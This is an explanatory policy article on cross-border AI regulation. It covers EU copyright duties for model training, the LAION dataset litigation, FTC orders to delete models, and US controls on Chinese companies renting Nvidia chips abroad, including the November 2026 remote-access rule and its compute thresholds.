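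The usual reply is that the EU only sets a condition for selling in its market, and the developer can stay out. Trade law has a precedent in the EU's 2009 ban on most products from commercial seal hunts, including hunts in Canada and Norway. The ban restricted what shops in Europe could sell but didn't make hunting in those countries illegal. The World Trade Organization accepted in 2014 that moral concerns could justify such a ban, although it objected to how the exceptions worked.

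This is a good answer to the charge that the EU is legislating for other countries, but it doesn't remove the practical burden. A seal hunter can sell one pelt in Europe and another in Japan, whereas a developer usually trains one large model for the whole world. Leaving European works out of the EU version therefore means leaving them out everywhere or paying for a second training run. For a company that wants European customers, a market condition may differ little from a worldwide rule.

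The wording of the Act causes a more serious difficulty. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) explains that recitals help to interpret an EU regulation but aren't legally binding, and describes a tension between recital 106 and Article 53. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with "Union law on copyright". A developer that trained in Texas could argue that EU copyright law, being territorial, didn't apply to the training, so its policy didn't need to cover it. Recital 106 plainly supports the opposite reading, but a court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

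It was unclear which law applies to models sold in the EU, so France's advisory council on copyright asked two experts in April 2025 to study the question, according to ActuIA's *The CSPLA launches a mission on the applicable law for AI models*. Milejska (2026) still found legal uncertainty for developers outside the EU.

Even on the broadest reading, the duty doesn't help a photographer directly. The European Commission enforces it, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The photographer can complain to the Commission but can't use Article 53 to make copying that was lawful in Texas an infringement in Paris. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, which might give the photographer a first clue that their work was used.

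### How LAION's dataset became Stable Diffusion

Several separate organisations contributed to Stable Diffusion. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, collects copies of web pages. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, searched them for pictures with captions and in March 2022 published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links and their captions. Researchers at a Munich university and the New York company Runway developed the model, using computing power from Stability AI in London. In August 2022 they released the weights for anyone to download.

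LAION's list contains links and captions but no images. Anyone who trains on it has to download the images, so the copying for training happens wherever the trainer's machines are. LAION also made copies to check that each caption matched its image.

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg over that checking. The regional court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because German law lets non-commercial bodies copy works for scientific research, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. It made no difference that companies could use the finished dataset for free.

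Critics call this arrangement "data laundering". A non-profit such as LAION gathers the data under a research exception, another body trains the model, and a company sells it. Each has an answer to a copyright claim. LAION can rely on the research exception, the trainer may have worked in a country with permissive law, and the seller can say, as Stability did in London, that the weights contain no copies. Kneschke lost against LAION, and Getty couldn't prove that the training took place in Britain.

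The participants may have had no such plan. University researchers needed computing power, Stability wanted a model to build a business on, and LAION wanted open data for research. Open release also made the project easier to scrutinise than most. Getty, for example, could search LAION's public list for its photographs. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* treats distributed development as a general feature of these models that makes responsibility harder to assign.

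The chain also makes mistakes hard to correct. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one. Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 the same month, but copies of the weights that other people had already made remained available.

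### Orders to delete a model

Some regulators have ordered companies to destroy models as well as the data used to train them. The best-known orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data and was by then bankrupt, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

The case against Everalbum, a Californian photo-storage app, was a better test of the idea. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept their photographs after they closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photographs and any models it had developed with its users' pictures. The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from the operator of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in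 its shops.

Deletion takes away what the company gained from breaking the law, whereas a fine may be worth paying if the model earns more than the fine. But deletion can be a very heavy penalty when only a small part of the training data was unlawful, because a developer usually can't remove that part's influence without retraining. European authorities have similar powers, according to the EDPB's opinion on AI models. They can order a company to erase the unlawfully processed data or, if that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself.

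An American order to delete a model can cover some copies abroad, because it binds the company. A company with staff and money in the United States would have to delete its weights from a server in Ireland as well as one in Virginia, and a court could punish it for refusing. The FTC can do this without entering the Irish data centre, but it has to know that the copy exists, and a file of weights is easy to hide.

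The FTC's order is much harder to enforce against an independent company that obtained the weights earlier. If that company has no presence in the United States and isn't helping the original company evade the order, an American court will usually have no power over it. A court in its own country is unlikely to enforce the order, for much the same reason that New York courts won't collect Greek fines. If the model is open-weight, there may be thousands of copies held by such companies.

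The country where a copy is running can issue its own order. If the Garante found that R1's weights contained unlawfully processed personal data, it could order the company in Milan to erase them, and it could check the servers. But a developer in Singapore who had already fine-tuned R1 into a new product might never hear of the order.

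## How did Chinese companies train on American chips they could not import?

A government can try to control the chips needed to train a model, though it can't recall every copy of one. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the aim is to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, including the AI models that would support them. The controls applied to the movement of chips, so until November 2026 they usually didn't cover a Chinese company that sent its data to chips in Malaysia or Japan.

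### What needed a licence

The October 2022 controls stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. A second round in October 2023 added the A800 and H800, as Asia Times recounts, and introduced the headquarters test, which took effect that November. The test depends on where the parent company is based, so ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, couldn't get around the ban by buying chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

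Exporters could in practice sell the chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre without a licence, because BIS never enforced the worldwide licence requirement in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The data centre could then rent the chips to ByteDance, as long as renting didn't itself count as an export.

When a company asked how the export rules applied to cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the customer. The service therefore fell outside the rules, and the provider didn't have to ask about the customer's nationality.

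The reply also covered the results a customer takes away, which in AI training would include the weights. BIS thought the provider normally wasn't the exporter of those results, because the customer got the main benefit from them. But a foreign customer couldn't be the exporter either, because the rules defined an exporter as a person in the United States. BIS was answering a question about storing data and running programs, years before anyone trained a large language model on rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) took the same position in a later opinion on software that people use online without downloading.

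There were exceptions. A provider that sent the customer controlled software or manuals was exporting them. Americans also needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly help certain missile projects, or chemical or biological weapons projects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warned that supplying chips or support for training a Chinese company's model could require a licence if the supplier knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, and a supplier may not avoid it by choosing not to look. These exceptions did not cover an ordinary commercial chatbot or recommendation system.

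| Transaction before November 2026 | Did it need an American licence? |
|---|---|
| Selling a top-end Nvidia chip to a buyer in China | Yes |
| Selling it to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes, from November 2023 |
| Selling it to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia | In practice, no |
| Renting it from that data centre to a Chinese company | Generally no, apart from weapons and military-intelligence work |
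| Shipping it on from that data centre to China | Yes |

Renting out an American chip in Malaysia was generally legal, but shipping it on to China without a licence is diversion, which is a crime if the people involved do it knowingly.

### The reported rentals

Most of the evidence about rentals comes from newspaper reports, which other publications have then summarised.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with hard drives full of training data. According to Asia Times' summary of the report, they rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, apparently without breaking any law. *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP article in Fortune, adds that they planned to take the finished models back to China. Neither Asia Times nor AFP names the engineers' employer.

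This case is the easiest to follow through the pipeline because people carried the files by hand. If the company collected its data in China, Chinese regulators had power over the collection and could have inspected the drives before the flight. Malaysian officials could enter the data centre where the model was trained, but Malaysia's trade ministry said that such servers weren't controlled goods under its law and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions. The weights were due to return to China, where the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires many public chatbots to register, would oversee inference hosting and deployment.

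BIS could see the exporter's records of the server sale, which would identify the buyer but probably not a Chinese company that rented the servers later. Of the three governments, only the United States had a policy against this kind of training, and it could not directly observe any of the four stages.

The second case is INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science (cited in Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace). Blackwell is the generation after the H100, and the United States has never allowed its export to China, although it now permits sales of the older H200.

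Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, made a much larger deal in December 2025. Tan reports that it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Japan is a close American ally, so Chinese companies weren't renting chips only in countries with weak ties to Washington.

According to Techzine's summary of a Financial Times report, which relied on people with direct knowledge, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Leasing capacity in data centres run by non-Chinese companies let them avoid the headquarters test. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and could train in China.

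The largest of these arrangements is ByteDance's with the Malaysian cloud company Aolani. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) relays a report by the technology site Tom's Hardware that ByteDance would get access to about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in 500 racks. The equipment would cost more than $2.5 billion, whereas Aolani had previously run about $100 million of hardware. Nvidia said it had no objection and that the deal complied with export controls, so the arrangement is better confirmed than most, even though this account is second-hand. But the report describes computing capacity in general, not training specifically, and ByteDance may want some of it to run services for its many users outside China.

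Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS, told Asia Times that Chinese companies can't import the chips but can export their data, train a model abroad and bring the model back. GDS has a commercial interest in this trade because it owns a quarter of DayOne, which has data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

The timing suggests regulatory arbitrage by Alibaba and ByteDance. The Financial Times' sources said training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling to China. They also said demand for training was growing faster than China could build data centres, which would have sent some of the work abroad anyway.

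### How large a model could they train?

Tan doubts that the smaller rentals matter much. Tan thinks INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude fewer" than the company would need to train a new one.

A rough calculation helps to test this. A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If a company gets 40% of that in practice and trains for 90 days, each chip contributes about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Multiplying by the number of chips gives these totals:

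| Customer | Chips | Approximate FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent | 15,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| ByteDance, through Aolani | 36,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months, using roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. INF Tech's chips could do about five times as much computation in 90 days. Tan's comparison therefore seems too strong if "frontier" includes a model like V3, which was among the best in the world when DeepSeek released it in December 2024. The comparison is more plausible for the leading models of 2026, whose developers use far more computing power.

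The figures for Tencent and ByteDance are much less ambiguous. Either deal would support a training run many times larger than V3's if the customer used all the chips for one model. The capacity of the 300 servers in Malaysia is harder to estimate because the chip model isn't public. With eight chips each, a common arrangement, they would hold about 2,400 chips, close to INF Tech's number.

### Megaspeed

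Lawful rental and diversion can begin with the same kind of sale, in which an exporter sends chips to a cloud company in Southeast Asia that says it will install them and rent them out. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on where the chips end up and who ultimately owns the cloud company. American and Singaporean investigators have been looking into such sales to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

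Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. That business was generally legal, but some of its Nvidia chips are suspected of having gone on to China.

US Senator Cotton (2025) set out the main allegations in a letter to the Commerce Department, relying on a New York Times investigation. He wrote that Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of American chips, equal to nearly 2% of one supplier's worldwide data-centre sales for a year. Its offices in Singapore and Malaysia were almost empty, and its executives were mostly in China. American officials had also found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Someone may have planned to ship those chips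 to China, but the data centre may equally have lacked the racks or power connection to install them.

The American authorities have confirmed less than this. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) on 16 November 2026, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement refers to criminal conduct "that may have occurred" and contains no finding that chips reached China.

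Singapore has confirmed an investigation into "potential false declarations" about servers that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore's police found no offence by the executive Alice Huang, but issued a warning and barred Huang from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

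On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations. American suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by the export rules, and BIS will normally refuse. The official reason was a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). This is a much lower standard than criminal proof, and the department didn't say that diversion had happened. Both countries' investigations were still open after the listing (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

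Megaspeed denies wrongdoing in general terms, saying it cooperated with the American inspections and takes export laws seriously. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A complete count, matched against Nvidia's sales records, could show whether any are missing. It wouldn't show who had used the remaining chips or who owns Megaspeed. Cotton describes Megaspeed as a spin-off of a Chinese state-owned company. If its ultimate parent was Chinese when it bought the chips, the exporter needed a licence even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

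Other cases more plainly involve smuggling. Singapore charged three men with fraud in March 2025 over servers that had gone to Malaysia and then to an unknown destination. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. The American departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Inspectors can count rented chips, which stay in the data centre, but American inspectors probably can't get to smuggled ones.

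### Why Washington left renting alone

In October 2023, BIS expressed concern that China could use rented computing power to undermine the controls, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its response to that year's rule. Tan says BIS could have restricted foreign data centres by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but chose not to. BIS had fewer tools for data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there isn't an export.

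CSET advised against controlling American providers that rented chips to Chinese customers. It thought few Chinese companies would want to rent as long as the chips available in China weren't much worse than those elsewhere. The headquarters test had also dealt with the case CSET considered most worrying, Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad. This was a reasonable judgement when the H800 had only just come under export controls. Chips available in China later fell further behind those elsewhere, and Chinese companies started renting on a large scale.

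American companies also stood to lose sales. Foreign data centres buy Nvidia chips partly to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan. Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing power keeps foreign developers tied to American technology. A duty to vet every customer might push data centres towards Chinese chips. That risk was limited in the short term because Chinese manufacturers had very few AI chips available for export.

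The intelligence argument for allowing these rentals is that American agencies can collect information about Chinese companies that use American cloud providers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the agencies obtain information about foreigners abroad from those providers. But this is a weak reason to allow the documented rentals, because INF Tech's chips were in Indonesia, Tencent's supplier was Japanese and ByteDance's was Malaysian. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent outside the United States partly because American agencies can collect less there.

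Relations with China probably mattered more. Washington can use the threat of restricting chip rentals only once, and Beijing can retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, China responded with broad limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in weapons and electronics. Both sides then suspended the measures for a year.

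The Megaspeed case provides some direct evidence of this caution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted to list the company for months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Megaspeed was suspected of diversion, so officials may have been even more reluctant to restrict lawful renting.

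Host countries also objected that a rule on renting would cost their data centres revenue and give American officials a say in which customers a Malaysian company, for example, may serve in Malaysia. Malaysia offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods subject to those governments' controls, but renting a server does not involve moving goods. BIS had too few staff to check compliance even with its hardware controls, so the providers would have had to do most of the vetting.

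Critics answer that it makes little sense to forbid a Chinese company to buy a chip but let it use the same chip over the internet. A company can train a model on a rented chip nearly as well as on one it owns. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring renting under export control, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the system. Supporters of controls also fear that Chinese developers will use rented American chips to catch up with American developers and take their customers.

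They also argue that leaving chip rental unrestricted reduces the bargaining power it is supposed to preserve. Washington has used its power over chip licences in negotiations with Beijing, including over rare earths, but a Chinese company that can rent 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia has less need of a licence to import weaker ones. Their argument seems right for chips used in training, though China's push to replace Nvidia's products with its own reduces the value of the licences anyway.

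The Bureau of Industry and Security took the critics' side in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) described new limits on supplying data centres that rent to Chinese companies as "a logical extension of existing controls".

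## Does the American rule of November 2026 stop the renting of chips through third countries?

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A data centre outside the United States that rents a large amount of American computing power to a Chinese company now needs an American licence for the chips, which BIS can still grant. Whether the renting stops depends on which licences BIS grants and whether it can find out who is using chips in buildings its officers have no right to enter.

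### Earlier attempts to control renting

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud computing. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and tell the department when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Officials would have learned who was renting, but nobody would have needed a licence to rent. The department hadn't finalised the proposal when President Trump took office a year later and revoked the executive order that the training reports were based on.

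The much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and it also created the control on model weights. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 BIS decided not to enforce the rule. This left exporters unsure which of the older requirements still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes the confusion over the headquarters test, which lasted until BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the test still applied.

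In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access itself. The same month, the government published conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) requires the final recipient to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese buyer of licensed chips thus had to screen its own remote users, while a Malaysian data centre renting better chips to a Chinese company had no such duty.

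Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the November rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, ABC News reported. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

### How section 744.24 works

The main change is a new section, 744.24, in the American export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses "SI" ("super intelligence") instead of "AI" in the rule because of Executive Order 14434. The new term does not change which chips the rule covers.

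BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity is not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) finds that the new rule narrows this position a good deal without fully overturning it. Section 744.24 works through the hardware. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if all of the following are true:

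- The chip will go into a data centre that provides computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- The amount of computing power is "significant", which means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

The data centre's location and owner make no difference, so Japanese and Malaysian cloud providers with Chinese customers are in the same position.

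"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the export rules, so a supplier that sells thousands of chips to a small start-up with an obvious Chinese customer can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects exporters and data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries.

A data centre needs a licence even if it finds its Chinese customer after buying the chips, because American export rules treat a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a transfer. For example, a Malaysian-owned company that lawfully buys 1,000 B200s to serve local banks would need a licence to rent 400 of them to a company from Shanghai a year later, even though no chip leaves the building. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export, such as one who bought the chips second-hand.

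Many American export rules exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. Section 744.24 has no such exemption, so it covers a server assembled in Taiwan if the server contains the controlled chips.

Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat of losing supplies is weaker against an operator whose halls are already full, but few operators could ignore it for long because customers want each new generation of Nvidia's chips. The deadline also puts in doubt many of the long-term contracts Chinese companies have in Southeast Asia.

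The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, because BIS reasons that they pose less of a threat to national security. Some of the capacity ByteDance rents in Malaysia may need no licence, because TikTok's feed is a system of this kind. The exemption will be difficult to police, because the same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next, and a provider that rents out whole servers may not be able to tell which one a customer is doing.

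For everything else, the rule covers inference hosting as well as training. A Chinese company that rents servers in Singapore to run a chatbot for Indonesian users can trigger the licence requirement even if it trained the model in China.

BIS will judge applications case by case, which is much milder than the near-automatic refusal that companies on the Entity List face. An administration that licenses H200 sales to China could also license H200 rentals in Malaysia, and a later one could refuse every application without changing the rule.

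### How much can a company train below the threshold?

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's computing power. It is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. A B200 does about 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so about 760 H100s or 333 B200s reach the threshold of 12 million. ByteDance's supplier planned to put 36,000 B200s in 500 racks, or 72 to a rack, so 333 of them would fill fewer than five racks.

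The rentals reported before the rule were all much larger:

| Customer | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwell chips, treated here as B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, through Aolani | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The cluster that DeepSeek used to train V3 in China had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, so a data centre renting out the same chips to a Chinese company today would need a licence.

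A customer just below the threshold, with 333 B200s running at 40% utilisation, could still perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. At that rate, the customer could match the computation used to train V3 in roughly four months. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, which EU law uses to identify the most capable models, would take about 13 months.

The threshold therefore does a good job of stopping a Chinese company from renting enough chips for a new frontier model. It doesn't prevent a company from training a model of V3's size, fine-tuning somebody else's open-weight model or running a modest chatbot. As training methods improve, developers will get better models from the same number of operations, so BIS would have to lower the threshold to keep up.

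Another weakness is that TPP measures installed capacity, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A customer that rents 300 chips for two years does far more computation than one that rents 600 for a month, but only the second is over the limit. A threshold in FLOP would avoid this, but to know whether it needed a licence, the supplier would have to predict how long the customer would use the chips.

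The rule covers providers that divide a large cluster among several buildings, because it counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that train one model together usually need the kind of links that make BIS count them together, because in ordinary large-scale training the chips have to exchange results constantly. Inference depends much less on such links, since each site can serve its own users.

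It is less clear how BIS would count several customers. Its introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". Three Chinese customers renting 150 B200s each from the same data centre would put it over the threshold if BIS adds them together, but not if it counts each customer separately. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the aggregation method as points on which companies should consider commenting, which they can do until 19 January 2027.

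### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

This licence requirement lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave, which section 744.24 alone does not always do. Under that section, a seller who knows of no Chinese customer has no reason to apply. A seller to a Malaysian buyer now has to apply anyway, and BIS can ask about the buyer's customers or attach conditions. INF Tech's chips were in Indonesia and ByteDance's supplier is Malaysian, so new shipments to either provider would need this licence. Tencent's supplier is in Japan, which isn't on the list.

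Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, as long as someone files reports on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over their local competitors. For example, Google can equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a country licence, but a Malaysian company can't. Section 744.24 still applies to both if they rent to Chinese companies above the threshold.

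Under the rule, Washington may also penalise host countries whose governments tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from the country, require more licences or downgrade its status in the export control system. It may also put the companies involved on the Entity List.

### Data centres inside the United States

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as "an important step". The title of the committee's statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), overstates the rule's effect. Section 744.24 doesn't cover chips that an American company buys and installs in Virginia, because nobody exports them. A Chinese company can generally still rent them over the internet, subject to the older restrictions on weapons and military-intelligence work.

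The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS fill this gap by adding remote access to the activities it can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports and transfers. The act wouldn't itself forbid any rental, and BIS would still have to write a rule specifying which customers and chips need a licence. In mid-November 2026 ABC News reported that the bill had passed the House, but it had not become law. A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, is aimed at the same gap.

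One argument for leaving American data centres open is that if the new rule moved Chinese training runs from Malaysia to Virginia, American agencies could watch them more closely, and a court could order the provider to stop serving a customer. Supporters of the act can reply that watching a training run doesn't prevent it, and that a Chinese company gets the same model from an American data centre as from a Malaysian one.

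They also point out that the 2024 proposal on customer checks never took effect, so BIS still has no general system for learning which foreign companies rent chips inside the United States. American officials could get a provider's records, but only if they already suspected the customer.

### Hidden owners

The headquarters test works only if the supplier can identify the customer's ultimate parent. A customer might be a new company whose registered shareholders are companies in countries that don't publish owners' names. Both the chip supplier and the data centre have to investigate, but neither can compel a shareholder to answer. A customer that lies about its parent breaks the law, and so does a supplier that ignores clear warning signs. But if the lie is convincing, the supplier may have no "knowledge" and therefore no duty to apply for a licence.

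A company can also be honest about where its headquarters are and still be under Chinese control. For example, it might have a real head office in Singapore while Chinese investors own most of its shares. BIS tells suppliers to look for Chinese ownership and control, but the licence requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Lawyers will probably disagree about which office counts as the headquarters when the directors meet in one country and the engineers work in another.

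### Chips made without American technology

Section 744.24 covers more than the products of American companies. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign-direct product rule for advanced chips, and most advanced chip factories use American technology.

This leaves mainly Chinese chips, and BIS has also tried to discourage their use. In May 2025 it warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, anywhere in the world, risked breaking American export law, because the chips' makers had probably used American technology without permission. The November rule tightens control over factories outside China too. Chipmakers must presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer comes from one of the affected countries.

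This gap is small as long as Chinese manufacturers have few AI chips to export. But every Chinese company that loses access to rented Nvidia chips has a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, so the rule could help Huawei become an alternative supplier, which would make the rule less effective.

### Taking the weights home

A company that trains abroad usually wants to bring the weights back. The AI Diffusion Rule would have regulated this step by requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some weights that companies produced abroad on controlled chips.

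Cloud providers would have been partly responsible. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a provider could in some cases have aided a violation if its customer exported a model without a licence. The provider was therefore supposed to ask what the customer planned to do with the model and apply for a licence if it needed one.

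The November rule removes this control. A Chinese company that trains a model lawfully, whether in Virginia, below the threshold or under a licence, can now generally take the weights to Shanghai without further permission. The same is true of models that Chinese companies trained in Malaysia before the rule.

By giving up the control on model weights, the United States mainly lost the ability to charge a company for moving them even if prosecutors couldn't prove that the company had obtained its chips unlawfully. The control would still have missed a model trained for 90 days on INF Tech's chips, but perhaps not one trained on Tencent's, which could just pass the 10²⁶ mark in that time. Weights are also easy to send home unnoticed. Without the control, the United States depends almost entirely on controlling the chips, and that control ends when the training run does.

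### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS also used the November rule to make claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If those projects already required licences, the companies that supplied or ran them could face penalties.

The law firm Wiley Rein concludes from BIS's old opinions on cloud computing that the export rules did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in restricted countries. The new rule supports this reading. BIS calls section 744.24 a "new control" and gives existing providers 90 days to apply, which would be an odd way to treat conduct that was already illegal.

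The government might have a stronger case against particular projects. If a supplier knew that a data centre was buying chips solely for one Chinese company, prosecutors could argue that the company was the real recipient and that the headquarters test of 2023 already required a licence. The old opinions dealt with providers selling capacity to customers in general and did not consider a data centre whose chips one customer had reserved for years. A court would have to decide whether that is still a service or amounts to handing over the hardware.

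### How will anyone know who is renting?

The Malaysian government seems to have had no list of who bought chips from American exporters or who rented them, although the exporters know their buyers and the data centres know their renters. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that on 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of chip customers in the country. He had asked Washington for the importers' names so that Malaysia could help enforce the American rules.

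Malaysia's government has cooperated more than its earlier defence of the rental trade suggested. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), Johari told data centres on 18 November to comply, and planned to notify all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. He also wanted American officials to explain how the licences would work and how the rule would affect services to third parties. A day later, a deputy minister announced a review of chip shipments, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Johari added, however, that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants and could not "simply accuse" anyone.

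Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has set limits on this cooperation. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepts American conditions on American companies but refuses any that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets. He was talking about exports of chips made in Malaysia, whereas section 744.24 concerns chips that data centres there import and use, so it is hard to tell from his remarks what Malaysia would do if BIS refused a licence to a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant.

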